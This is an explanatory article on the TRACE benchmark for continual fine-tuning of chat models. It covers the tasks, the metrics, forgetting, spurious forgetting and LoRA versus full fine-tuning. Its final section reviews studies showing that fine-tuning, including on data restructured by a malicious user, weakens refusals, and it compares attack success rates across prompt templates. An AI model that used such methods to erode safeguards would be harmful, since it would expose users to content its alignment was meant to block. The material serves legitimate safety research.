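# TRACE: a benchmark for what aligned language models lose under continual fine-tuning

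## How a TRACE run is set up and scored

TRACE is a benchmark that measures what an AI chat model loses when developers train it further on new tasks. Researchers, most of them at Fudan University in Shanghai, released it in October 2023. Several unrelated AI papers are also called *TRACE*, including one from 2026 on a training method and another from 2026 on grading written reasoning. A run starts with a model that already follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. The experimenter trains it on eight tasks, one after another, then measures how well it still does those tasks and how much it has kept of its original abilities.

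Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *TRACE* that nobody can afford to rebuild a model from scratch each time users need a new language or specialty, so developers will update existing models in steps. They want to know how much of their earlier abilities the models lose during these updates.

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text. To produce an aligned model, they then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. Continual learning means training one model on a series of tasks, with access only to the current task's data. Its best-known hazard is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new sharply reduces performance on earlier abilities.

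Sequential fine-tuning (SeqFT) is the simplest form of continual learning. It updates all of a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, on one task after another, with no protection against forgetting. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the weights and trains small matrices that form a low-rank correction to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the correction might be the product of a 4,096 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 4,096 matrix, so training adjusts about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Replay mixes a small share of earlier data into the training data for the current task. It departs slightly from the definition of continual learning because it requires keeping old data.

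Wang and colleagues had two complaints about the benchmarks that existed in 2023. One was that the tasks were easy and probably already familiar to the models. The best-known suite consisted of five text-classification datasets, including news articles to sort by topic and Amazon reviews, and a longer version added ten similar datasets. These datasets had since gone into Flan, a large collection of instruction-tuning data, so a model might have learned the tasks before the experiment began. Training a model on a task it already knows presumably changes its weights very little, so there is little forgetting to observe.

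The other complaint was that earlier benchmarks scored models only on the target tasks. A company that fine-tunes a chat model on meeting summaries also needs to know whether the model can still do arithmetic, follow an unusual request and refuse a dangerous one.

### The eight tasks

Wang and colleagues looked for datasets that most models had not trained on, were hard for large models, and differed from one another. The table lists their choices in the default training order. Its last column gives the number of epochs, or full passes through a task's training data, first for runs that update all the weights and then for LoRA.

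| Order | Dataset | What the model has to do | Language | Metric | Epochs (full / LoRA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C-STANCE | Judge whether a social-media post supports, opposes or is neutral toward a given target | Chinese | Accuracy | 1 / 5 |
| 2 | FOMC | Classify a statement on US monetary policy as dovish, hawkish or neutral | English | Accuracy | 1 / 3 |
| 3 | MeetingBank | Summarize a city council transcript | English | ROUGE-L | 5 / 7 |
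| 4 | Py150 | Write the next line of a program | Python | Edit similarity | 5 / 5 |
| 5 | ScienceQA | Answer a multiple-choice school science question and give reasons | English | Accuracy | 1 / 3 |
| 6 | NumGLUE-cm | Solve an arithmetic problem that needs common sense | English | Accuracy | 5 / 5 |
| 7 | NumGLUE-ds | Solve an arithmetic problem that needs specialist knowledge | English | Accuracy | 5 / 5 |
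| 8 | 20Minuten | Simplify a news article | German | SARI | 5 / 7 |

In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) print a sample from nearly every TRACE task, and the samples show how varied the tasks are. In the C-STANCE sample, a post calls early bilingual training for children feasible; the target is bilingual parenting, and the correct answer is "support". The targets in the C-STANCE test set never occur in its training set. The MeetingBank sample is a Denver council vote on a million-dollar incentive for a bottling company. A ScienceQA question asks what shows that a boy acquired his ability to fly a kite, and the reference answer also explains inherited and acquired traits. The NumGLUE answers are just numbers. In one example, a parking lot has 48 wheels and the answer is 12, the number of cars.

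The "ds" in NumGLUE-ds stands for "domain specific", according to *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers* (2026). The Chen sample, a chemistry problem about moles of ammonium iodide, is consistent with that reading. For Py150, Wang and colleagues had no answer key to the original test set, so they cut each program at a random point and used the next line as the answer.

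Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. *SAE-FD* (2026), which follows the official scoring procedure for these tasks, counts an answer to C-STANCE, FOMC or NumGLUE as correct only if the whole output matches the reference exactly. For ScienceQA it checks only the first letter, so the model's reasons don't affect the score. A model that puts its correct answers inside full sentences can therefore score zero.

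The other metrics give partial credit. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in the summary and the reference. Edit similarity is higher when fewer character changes are needed to turn the generated line of code into the reference line. SARI compares a simplified text with both the original and a reference, and gives credit for words correctly added, deleted or kept.

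Chen and colleagues warn that scores on such different scales are not directly comparable. For example, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, one of the models in the original study, scores 0.395 on 20Minuten with six examples in the prompt and no training, and 0.408 after training. On FOMC, the corresponding scores are 0.483 and 0.735. The average counts both tasks equally, even though the 20Minuten score barely changes.

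According to the TRACE paper, each dataset has 5,000 training and 2,000 test examples, or 40,000 and 16,000 in all. NumGLUE-cm can't have that many distinct questions, because it comes from the first task in *NumGLUE* (2022), which has only about 400 examples. Its test set probably had 81 questions, since all fifteen NumGLUE-cm scores that Wang and colleagues list for sequential fine-tuning are multiples of 1/81, to three decimals. Each question would then be worth about 1.2 percentage points.

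### Training the models

Wang and colleagues tested five chat models: LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and LLaMA-2-13B-Chat from Meta, Vicuna-7B-V1.5 and Vicuna-13B-V1.5 from the Large Model Systems Organization, and Baichuan 2-7B-Chat from the Chinese company Baichuan. In these names, 7B and 13B mean 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, or weights.

TRACE compared four conditions. Two were SeqFT and LoRA, as described above. The third, replay, added 10% of the data from past tasks and examples from LIMA, a small collection of carefully chosen instructions and answers, to help the model retain its original alignment training. The fourth, in-context learning, involved no training. The model received six solved examples in its prompt, which indicates how well it can do the tasks without any change to its weights.

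The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, was 0.00001 for SeqFT and replay and 0.0001 for LoRA. LoRA usually takes a higher rate, so the tenfold difference is unsurprising. The LoRA runs also trained for 40 epochs in total, against 28 for the others. A gap between LoRA and SeqFT in these results therefore reflects the training schedule as well as the method. All runs used a batch size of 128 and no weight decay, on a machine with eight Nvidia A100 processors.

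The training schedule is somewhat uncertain. In a side experiment, Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat for one, three or five epochs per task. Their five-epoch scores are identical on every task to those of the main SeqFT run, although the stated settings for that run give three of the tasks only one epoch. Either they loosely labelled the main run as the five-epoch result, or the main run had more training than the stated settings imply.

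Task order also affects the final score. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat finished SeqFT with an average of 0.487 in the default order, but 0.329 when Wang and colleagues put the NumGLUE tasks first and ScienceQA last. Scores for newer models vary similarly. In *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026), Llama 3 8B finished SeqFT at 39.2, 29.8 or 20.1 out of 100, depending on which of three orders was used.

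### Testing what the model had before

Six standard tests cover general ability:

- MMLU: multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level
- GSM8K: grade-school math word problems
- BIG-Bench Hard (BBH): 23 reasoning tasks
- TyDiQA: questions about short passages in 11 languages
- BoolQ: yes-or-no questions that test reading comprehension
- PIQA: everyday physical common sense

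Wang and colleagues ran them in OpenCompass, an open evaluation toolkit, with its default settings. Their write-up has small inconsistencies. They report results for GSM8K but don't include it in their description of the test suite. The text lists no solved examples in the TyDiQA prompt, but the results table lists one.

For MMLU, BoolQ and PIQA, the toolkit compares the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, and the model writes nothing. GSM8K, BBH and TyDiQA require written output. To encourage step-by-step reasoning, GSM8K prompts include eight worked solutions and BBH prompts include three. A model that has started giving one-word answers could keep its MMLU score and still fail at GSM8K.

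Open-ended requests, such as drafting an email, have no answer key, so Wang and colleagues used another model, GPT-4, as the judge. For each request, GPT-4 compared an answer from the original model with one from the fine-tuned version. It had to pick the more helpful answer or declare a tie, and give reasons. Model judges can favor an answer because of its position, so GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they counted a pair when the two verdicts disagreed.

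The requests included 175 from the Self-Instruct dataset and 300 from LIMA. The replayed models had an advantage here because their replay data also included material from LIMA, even if not the same prompts. The safety comparison used the same procedure with a separate set of harmful prompts, and GPT-4 chose the less harmful answer. Only the two LLaMA-2 models went through the judged comparisons.

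### The formulas

Write R(t, i) for the model's score on task i after it has finished training on task t. Overall performance (OP) is the average score on all tasks trained so far, measured after the latest one:

OP(t) = [R(t, 1) + R(t, 2) + … + R(t, t)] / t

Backward transfer (BWT) is the average change in each earlier task's score since the model learned it. Negative values mean forgetting. In its usual form the formula is:

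BWT(t) = [(R(t, 1) − R(1, 1)) + … + (R(t, t−1) − R(t−1, t−1))] / (t − 1)

Wang and colleagues print t as the divisor, but this version uses t − 1 because the score on the latest task has had no time to change, which leaves only t − 1 differences to average.

The other three measures compare the fine-tuned model with the original. If G(0, j) is the original model's score on general test j, and G(t, j) its score after task t, then for M tests:

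General Ability Delta(t) = [(G(t, 1) − G(0, 1)) + … + (G(t, M) − G(0, M))] / M

Instruction Following Delta and Safety Delta have the same form, with the instruction-following and safety datasets in place of the general tests. Wang and colleagues present win, tie and loss rates as a substitute for computing these two deltas, because their judge compares two answers and doesn't give each model a separate score to subtract.

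### A worked example

The SeqFT run of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat shows how OP and BWT work. These are its scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Just after learning it | After all eight tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-STANCE | 0.500 | 0.454 | −0.046 |
| FOMC | 0.735 | 0.609 | −0.126 |
| MeetingBank | 0.523 | 0.457 | −0.066 |
| Py150 | 0.580 | 0.512 | −0.068 |
| ScienceQA | 0.764 | 0.637 | −0.127 |
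| NumGLUE-cm | 0.383 | 0.272 | −0.111 |
| NumGLUE-ds | 0.582 | 0.548 | −0.034 |
| 20Minuten | 0.408 | 0.408 | – |

The eight final scores add up to 3.897, so their average, the OP, is 0.487. The seven changes add up to −0.578, and dividing by seven gives −0.083, the BWT that Wang and colleagues report. Their printed formula would divide by eight and give −0.072, so they evidently divided by t − 1. The reported BWT for the 13B LLaMA model also matches only when the sum is divided by seven. Chen and colleagues divide by t − 1 as well.

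The summary of results gives this BWT as "−8.3%", which means 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. The model averaged 0.581 on the seven tasks just after learning each one, so it lost about 14% of that score. The NumGLUE-cm result should be read with some caution because the test has only 81 questions, so the fall from 0.383 to 0.272 amounts to nine answers.

Both measures also depend on when they are taken. After the fifth task, ScienceQA, this model's FOMC score was exactly zero and its BWT was −0.253. After the next task, the FOMC score was back up to 0.595 without any further FOMC training. The final BWT of −0.083 does not reflect this temporary drop.

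### Changes in later studies

Researchers now often change TRACE's setup, which makes it risky to compare OP scores across papers. *Sparse Subspace-to-Expert Sharing for Task-Agnostic Continual Learning* (2026) and *SAE-FD* both use 500 test examples per task. Chen and colleagues update all the weights but follow the longer epoch schedule that Wang and colleagues used only for LoRA.

Maximum prompt length also differs between papers. Chen and colleagues count an average of 3,550 tokens (words or pieces of words) per MeetingBank input, and they discard any prompt over 2,048 tokens in both training and testing. The limit in *SAE-FD* is 512. Wang and colleagues chose MeetingBank because it requires understanding a long text as a whole, and it tests that ability much less under limits like these.

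*SAE-FD* also scores 20Minuten with ROUGE-L instead of SARI. Its final 20Minuten score for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat is 22.5 out of 100, while the original SeqFT run reached 40.8. The training methods differ, but SARI scores on this task hardly vary with the method, so most of the gap probably comes from the metric. Averaged over eight tasks, the gap lowers OP by about 2.3 points.

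## Reading the scores for tasks, general ability and instruction following

In the 2023 runs, replay gave the best results on the eight tasks for every model, and LoRA gave the worst for four of the five. The table shows overall performance (OP) after all eight tasks, out of 100, with backward transfer (BWT) in parentheses. | Method | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | Vicuna-7B-V1.5 | Vicuna-13B-V1.5 | Baichuan 2-7B-Chat |
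|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | 38.9 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 46.9 | 44.6 |
| SeqFT | 48.7 (−8.3) | 49.9 (−7.0) | 49.2 (−8.4) | 51.7 (−5.9) | 43.4 (−15.4) |
| LoRA | 12.7 (−45.7) | 28.0 (−36.5) | 33.4 (−23.7) | 31.6 (−28.4) | 43.8 (−9.0) |
| Replay | 55.5 (+2.6) | 56.6 (+0.4) | 55.3 (+0.2) | 56.9 (+0.6) | 51.7 (+1.1) |

After the full course of training, all five LoRA models scored lower than they had with six examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. With replay, the models improved slightly on earlier tasks while learning later ones, presumably because training still included some of the earlier data.

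### Losses outside the eight tasks

OP and BWT cover only the tasks in the sequence. For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat under SeqFT, the six general tests changed as follows:

| Test | Original model | After SeqFT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.56 | 46.43 | −0.13 |
| GSM8K | 26.08 | 3.49 | −22.59 |
| BBH | 40.23 | 30.11 | −10.12 |
| TyDiQA | 23.47 | 33.23 | +9.76 |
| BoolQ | 70.55 | 77.89 | +7.34 |
| PIQA | 76.22 | 76.50 | +0.28 |

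The six changes add up to −15.46, so their average, the General Ability Delta, is −2.58. The average drop is small even though this model lost 87% of its GSM8K score, because gains on TyDiQA and BoolQ cancel about half of the losses.

Replay did not prevent this, although a developer who looked only at OP and BWT would have considered the replay runs successful. The replay version of the same model had a positive BWT but scored 3.03 on GSM8K. All five models scored between 2 and 9 on GSM8K after either SeqFT or replay.

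The two 13B models lost more general ability on average than the 7B models under SeqFT. LLaMA-2-13B-Chat had a General Ability Delta of −13.32, and its BBH score fell from 49.70 to 19.47.

Some of these figures are inconsistent. Wang and colleagues' abstract says the 13B LLaMA model fell from 28.8% to 2% on GSM8K, while their results table puts the fall at 43.14 to 2.12. The model lost nearly all its accuracy in both versions, but the drop in the table is much larger. They also quote 41.88 and 46.43 as General Ability Deltas for the two LLaMA models, when these are MMLU scores. The table lists deltas of −5.13 and −6.18 for the LoRA versions of Vicuna, but the scores in those rows give −5.31 and −6.81, so the digits were apparently transposed.

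Instruction following also got worse. GPT-4 compared the fine-tuned models' answers with the original model's. The SeqFT model won 12% of the comparisons, tied 30% and lost 58%. The replay model won 15%, tied 31% and lost 55%, even though its training data included LIMA examples. In a separate comparison using the 13B LLaMA model, all three training methods gave worse results than the original model, and LoRA gave the worst.

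We can't tell from these verdicts why an answer lost. A model that has learned to reply in a few words will often seem less helpful than one that writes a paragraph, even to a judge told to ignore length. This is a real loss for the user, even if the model still has the ability to give a better answer.

### Scores that fall to zero and come back

Some of the lowest task scores are hard to explain as lost knowledge. For example, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's score on FOMC fell from 0.658 to zero after training on ScienceQA. It regained most of that score after the next task, NumGLUE-cm, which consists of arithmetic problems and has nothing to do with monetary policy. The other four models showed the same pattern under SeqFT. Their FOMC scores were 0.03 or lower after ScienceQA and rebounded one task later.

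FOMC has three possible answers, and Wang and colleagues balanced the classes, so a model that guessed a letter for every question would score about 0.33. A lack of knowledge about central banks is therefore not enough to explain a score of zero.

The most likely explanation is that the form of the answer changed. The ScienceQA prompt asks for an answer and reasons, so thousands of training examples teach the model to write a letter followed by an explanation. If it does the same for FOMC, exact matching marks the answer wrong even when the letter is correct. NumGLUE-cm then trains the model to give bare answers again, so its FOMC answers can match. This is an inference from the scores and the scoring rule, not from the models' outputs, but the replay runs are consistent with it. With some FOMC examples still in the training data, the 7B LLaMA model's FOMC score rose from 0.785 to 0.807 at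 the same step.

The same effect probably accounts for most of the gap between the two task orders, since they end with different answer styles. The second order ends with ScienceQA, and in that last step FOMC fell from 0.587 to 0 and C-STANCE from 0.470 to 0. No later task restored the bare-letter answers, so both zeros went into the final average. OP was 0.487 for the first order and 0.329 for the second, and these two tasks account for 0.133 of that 0.158 difference.

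Some later researchers have studied task order. *Analytic Subspace Routing* (2025) uses both of the original task sequences, and *The Parts Are Greater Than the Sum* (2026) tests automated task sequencing on TRACE. *Training Prompt Matters* (2026) changes the scoring. It uses six of the eight tasks and scores them all with ROUGE-L, which gives at least a little credit for a correct letter inside a longer answer, so its scores are not comparable with the original ones.

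The worst result in the 2023 study, LoRA's OP of 12.7 for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, also depends heavily on the last task, 20Minuten. The model averaged about 0.34 on the first seven tasks just before training on 20Minuten and 0.09 afterwards, with zero on ScienceQA and both NumGLUE tasks and 0.004 on Py150. It may have started to answer most prompts with a paragraph of simplified German, which would produce scores like these, but this is a guess.

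MeetingBank rose instead, from 0.037 to 0.121. In all four LLaMA and Vicuna runs with LoRA, its summaries scored 0.08 or less after the two NumGLUE tasks, then recovered a little after 20Minuten, which trains the model to write at length again. A summary of only a few words scores very low on ROUGE-L, so answer length could explain the rise too.

The score on a single task can vary widely even when the task order stays the same. In the side experiment on training length, the final FOMC score was 0.63 with one epoch per task, 0.28 with three and 0.609 with five. A difference of a few points in OP between two single runs is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

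A wrong format is still a failure for anyone whose software has to read the answer. But a clearer prompt or a more tolerant answer parser may fix it easily, while lost knowledge is harder to restore.

### Short answers and the general tests

The collapse on GSM8K may have a similar cause. Both NumGLUE tasks train the model on thousands of examples in which the prompt "Solve the following math problem" is followed by only a number. The model may then skip the working on GSM8K, even though the prompt includes worked solutions, and it would usually get multi-step problems wrong as a result. If so, it might still be able to do the arithmetic when made to write out the steps.

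This is also an inference, but Wang and colleagues have evidence consistent with it. When they ran BBH after each task in the sequence, reasoning scores rose after ScienceQA, whose answers include explanations, and fell after the other tasks, including the two mathematical ones. Their method, Reasoning-augmented Continual Learning (RCL), left GSM8K scores 12.7 points higher than SeqFT did, although RCL also used far less training data.

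The per-task BBH results for the 13B LLaMA model look even more like a format problem. Under SeqFT, its score fell from 65.6 to 4.0 on "navigate", which asks whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, and from 92.4 to 4.4 on "web of lies", a puzzle about who is telling the truth. Both are yes-or-no tasks, so guessing would score about 50. The version trained with replay scored 60.0 and 61.2, respectively.

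Shorter answers may have raised TyDiQA scores. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Chinese and German training data helped, with some transfer to other languages. But the 13B model's exact-match score rose from 0.72 to 40.22 in Korean and from 2.39 to 24.54 in Arabic, and none of the eight tasks is in either language. TyDiQA's main score, F1, measures word overlap with a short reference answer and penalizes extra words. The original chat model may often have given the right answer inside a longer sentence. The English F1 score doesn't fit this explanation, because it fell from 37.14 to 28.61. Still, some of the +9.76 gain in the worked example may have the same cause as the −22.59 drop.

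Answer format can't explain all of the drops in score. The model generates no text on MMLU, yet under SeqFT LLaMA-2-13B-Chat fell from 54.61 to 41.88 and Vicuna-13B from 56.16 to 37.93. A new preference for certain answer letters might explain part of this, but real loss of knowledge is at least as plausible.

### Spurious forgetting

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested the difference between losing knowledge and losing access to it. They treat performance on a task as the sum of underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to the task. "Alignment" here has a narrower meaning than in "aligned model". Forgetting is spurious when a model loses task alignment but keeps the underlying knowledge.

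Real datasets overlap with what a model saw in pretraining, so the experiment used 200,000 invented people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and workplace. A model was pretrained from scratch on biographies of 100,000 of them, then fine-tuned to answer questions about those same people. This first task taught the model how to answer, but no new facts. A second task had the same kind of questions about 20,000 people the model had never encountered.

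Accuracy on the first task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of the second task's 62,500 steps. To find out whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues retrained saved copies of the model on half of the first task's questions for one epoch, then tested them on the other half. This retraining could not have restored lost facts about the held-out half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps, and to 96% for the copy from the end of the second task. Nearly all of the apparent forgetting was therefore spurious, with perhaps four points of real loss.

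They traced the early damage largely to the model's bottom layers, which are closest to the input. Freezing these layers, including the input embeddings, raised final accuracy on the first task from 11% to as much as 44%, while accuracy on the second stayed above 99%. Freezing is only a partial remedy, since replaying 20% of the old data raised first-task accuracy to 77%.

Zheng and colleagues then ran TRACE on a newer model, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. Training on ScienceQA cut its C-STANCE score from 44.10 to 0 and its FOMC score from 37.06 to 0. After training on the next task, the scores rose to 41.79 and 62.41. FOMC was then well above its level before the drop, with no further FOMC training, which is very hard to explain if the model had lost the knowledge.

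With the bottom three layers frozen throughout, the two scores after ScienceQA were 50.92 and 58.33. Freezing raised the average final score on the eight tasks from 47.38 to 53.20. The gain was larger in the middle of the sequence. After five tasks, the average was 57.1 with freezing and 35.6 without. However, 61% of the final gain came from NumGLUE-cm, where the score rose from 27.15 to 55.55, and that task's test set probably has only 81 questions.

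The ScienceQA score never recovered in these runs. It fell from 59.34 to 24.50 after the next task and ended at 23.92. Freezing three or six layers did not help, as the score still ended at exactly 23.92. The three identical scores might mean that the model had settled into a fixed response, or there may be an error in the tables.

The TRACE replication strongly supports the view that some of the forgetting is spurious, but it doesn't show how much. The retraining test that separated knowledge from access was run on the invented biographies, where the researchers controlled every fact. *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Weiwei Wang, 2025) proposes distinguishing spurious from real forgetting during training by checking whether a model's internal representations stay similar while its first few output tokens go wrong. The reported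 accuracy is 86% to 91%, but the main measurements of output tokens come from other text-classification datasets, so they don't establish how much of the forgetting on TRACE is spurious.

### Whether LoRA forgets less

Wang and colleagues list as a main finding that full fine-tuning learns the target tasks better than LoRA but does more harm to general ability. Their own table supports the second half of this for only three of the five models. These are the changes from each original model, with the two misprinted deltas corrected:

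| Model | General Ability Delta (SeqFT / LoRA) | GSM8K (SeqFT / LoRA) | BoolQ (SeqFT / LoRA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | −2.58 / −7.03 | −22.59 / −11.37 | +7.34 / −17.12 |
| Vicuna-7B-V1.5 | −2.77 / −5.31 | −19.78 / −4.76 | −0.82 / −11.32 |
| Baichuan 2-7B-Chat | −2.89 / −1.83 | −28.96 / −10.47 | +1.99 / −1.86 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | −13.32 / −7.78 | −41.02 / −18.42 | +0.58 / −12.54 |
| Vicuna-13B-V1.5 | −9.27 / −6.81 | −33.28 / −13.95 | +0.98 / −14.74 |

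In every model, LoRA preserved much more GSM8K performance than SeqFT but lost more on BoolQ. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, for example, ended at 14.71 on GSM8K with LoRA and 3.49 with SeqFT. Which method looks better on average depends on how these differences offset each other.

Outside TRACE, the best-known evidence in LoRA's favor comes from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2024). They trained models on code or mathematics and then measured how well the models retained earlier abilities. After instruction tuning on code, the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.414 on those measures and a LoRA model scored 0.509. In mathematics the scores were almost equal, at 0.559 for full fine-tuning and 0.567 for LoRA. Forgetting also tended to get worse with longer training.

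*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) finds that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning even when both fit the new task equally well, so LoRA doesn't forget less only because it learns less. But in a test on the small language model RoBERTa-base, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning when the learning rate was large. This matters for TRACE because LoRA's learning rate there was ten times that of SeqFT.

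Where LoRA has an advantage, it is also limited. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), plain LoRA lost a substantial part of its earlier performance, and adding a penalty on changes to important weights recovered about four percentage points.

Neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning is consistently better on newer models. The 2026 paper on an unrelated training method, also called *TRACE*, trains five models on mathematics, medicine and code in turn, and averages their final scores in the three fields. LoRA scored much higher than full fine-tuning on LLaMA3-8B (46.33 against 27.47) and Qwen2.5-14B (62.34 against 41.56), and slightly higher on a 1.5B DeepSeek model. It scored lower on LLaMA2-7B (21.55 against 26.34) and slightly lower on Qwen3-32B. On Qwen3-32B, LoRA scored higher in mathematics (62.40 against 50.64) but much lower in medicine (49.80 against 67.40), so even for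 a single model the choice depends on which ability the developer most needs.

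## Checking whether safety has eroded

In 2023, Wang and colleagues found little sign that training on the eight tasks had made the LLaMA-2 chat models less safe. They took 178 prompts from CoNa, a dataset of instructions that ask for hateful speech, and had GPT-4 compare the models' answers from before and after the training. GPT-4 rated the two answers equally harmful in most pairs. They concluded that continual learning on general tasks leaves safety "largely unaffected".

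The test was narrow. CoNa covers one kind of harm, and its prompts are direct requests, without the tricks people use to get around refusals. Both models belong to the LLaMA-2 family, which Meta had given extensive safety training. It's also unclear whether the published results cover both models, because the text mentions both sizes but the caption of the results chart mentions only the 13B model.

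The win rate, which Wang and colleagues used in place of the Safety Delta, only measures how safe the trained model is relative to the original. Two refusals count as a tie, and so do two equally hateful answers. If the original model already refuses nearly every CoNa prompt, the trained model has almost no chance of winning, so any loss of safety would show up in the share of losses. A trained model that complied with one prompt in six would still tie on about 83% of the prompts.

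### How many answers got worse

Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues (2025), in *Sculpting Subspaces*, repeated the comparison to test adaptive SVD, a method that limits which directions in the weights fine-tuning can change. They list these safety results against the original LLaMA-2-7B-Chat:

| Method | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqFT | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| LoRA | 0% | 86% | 14% |
| Replay | 0% | 88% | 12% |
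| Adaptive SVD | 18% | 78% | 4% |

The rows for the three older methods may be copies of the 2023 results. Nayak and colleagues don't say whether they reran those methods, but their table of task scores lists SeqFT with an average of 23.0 and a BWT of −8.3. In *TRACE*, the 23.0 comes from a run with 500 training examples per task and the −8.3 from the main run with 5,000. A single new run would be very unlikely to reproduce both.

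If the safety rows have the same origin, they fit the 2023 description of mostly ties. But the older methods have no wins, so the trained model lost every comparison that GPT-4 didn't judge a tie. On 178 prompts, the loss rates amount to about 25 losses for LoRA, 21 for replay and 4 for SeqFT.

A model can lose a comparison without writing hate speech, since GPT-4 may have rated a refusal with an explanation above a blunt one. SeqFT's low loss rate may just reflect a model that had learned to answer in a few words, which left little room for anything harmful. The figures are compatible with a modest decline in safety for LoRA and replay, but they don't establish one.

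Adaptive SVD's answers beat the original model's on 18% of the prompts, which is puzzling because the three older methods' answers never did. A different version of the judge could explain this, and in that case the rows are not comparable. Adaptive SVD also lost to the original model slightly more often than SeqFT did, so the table is weak evidence that adaptive SVD preserves safety better.

### A contrary finding from the same month

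Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, also studied LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and reached a much less reassuring conclusion. They fine-tuned it for one epoch on harmless data, with the officially recommended settings, then gave it 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5.

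The rate of harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1% after training on Alpaca (from one to about 53 out of 330) and from 0.6% to 12.1% after Dolly. Both datasets are collections of general instructions and answers. After LLaVA-Instruct, which trains a model to follow instructions about images, the rate rose from 0% to 18.8%. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after Alpaca. The system prompt stayed the same within each comparison, so it can't explain the increase.

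These results conflict less with TRACE than the two conclusions suggest, because a model with a harmfulness rate of 16% would still tie in most comparisons. The loss rates for LoRA and replay are close to Qi and colleagues' figures, although losing a comparison is not the same as scoring 5.

SeqFT's 2% is harder to explain. Qi and colleagues also updated all the weights and used the same batch size of 128, but their learning rate was twice as high, which may have contributed to the difference. When they varied the settings on Alpaca, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage to safety.

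### Narrow tasks and general instructions

The training data also differed. Alpaca and Dolly teach a model to do whatever the user asks, while most TRACE tasks teach it to produce a label, a number or a line of code. It is plausible that only the first kind of data teaches a model to put helpfulness before caution.

Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I do (Safely)*, tested this idea by fine-tuning LLaMA-2 7B on seven datasets with definite correct answers, including BoolQ, GSM8K, MMLU and PIQA. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that a model answers instead of refusing. They found that well-meaning users who used the usual prompts for each dataset were unlikely to end up with a harmful model. However, a malicious user could restructure the same datasets into innocent-looking data that did weaken refusals, so the way examples are written matters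 as well as their subject.

Other results on GSM8K are less consistent with this pattern. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a LLaMA2-7B model on three harmless tasks and averaged its attack success rate over three sets of harmful prompts. The rate was 6.2% after SST2 (labelling film reviews as positive or negative), 46.4% after Python programming and 66.0% after GSM8K.

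Answer length may be one reason. SST2 answers are labels, like those in C-STANCE and FOMC, while GSM8K and the programming data contain explanations. Training on labels may mostly preserve how a model answers open-ended requests. This is only a guess from three datasets, and the model was probably more fragile than LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, because Alssum and colleagues started from the base model and gave it their own safety training on 10,000 examples, without the reinforcement learning from human feedback that Meta used.

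TRACE's safety results offer mixed support for the training-data explanation. Replay, which added general instructions from LIMA, had more losses than SeqFT, which fits the explanation. But LoRA, which used no such data, had the most losses.

If longer answers do carry more risk, RCL may too, because it adds written reasoning to every task. Wang and colleagues discuss RCL under a heading that mentions both instruction following and safety, but they give figures only for instruction following.

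### Harm categories and prompt templates

Hate speech may be one of the harms that LLaMA-2 resists best. In Qi and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on harmless data damaged safety most consistently in malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning, all of which a test limited to hate speech would miss.

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, show how much the choice of test prompts can matter. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K and tested it on direct harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used set of 520, and DirectHarm4, a set of 400 they wrote in four categories where fine-tuned models had often failed.

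They also varied the prompt template, the fixed text around each user's message. The table gives attack success rates when training and testing used the same template. The rates after fine-tuning are averages over three runs.

| Template | AdvBench (before / after) | DirectHarm4 (before / after) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal chat format | 0.19% / 0.26% | 2.75% / 11.00% |
| Chat format with Meta's safety prompt | 0.00% / 0.32% | 0.00% / 18.08% |
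| Alpaca format inside chat markers | 0.00% / 4.55% | 4.75% / 46.42% |
| Minimal plain-text format | 0.19% / 4.74% | 11.75% / 40.08% |
| Alpaca format without chat markers | 0.19% / 10.83% | 16.25% / 57.50% |

With the minimal chat format, a developer who tested only on AdvBench would have seen almost no change, while the rate of harmful answers on DirectHarm4 quadrupled. The choice of test set may explain part of the disagreement over GSM8K. One of Eiras and colleagues' two test sets apparently comes from AdvBench, where the damage is hardest to see. On the other, the model already answered 19% of the prompts harmfully before any fine-tuning.

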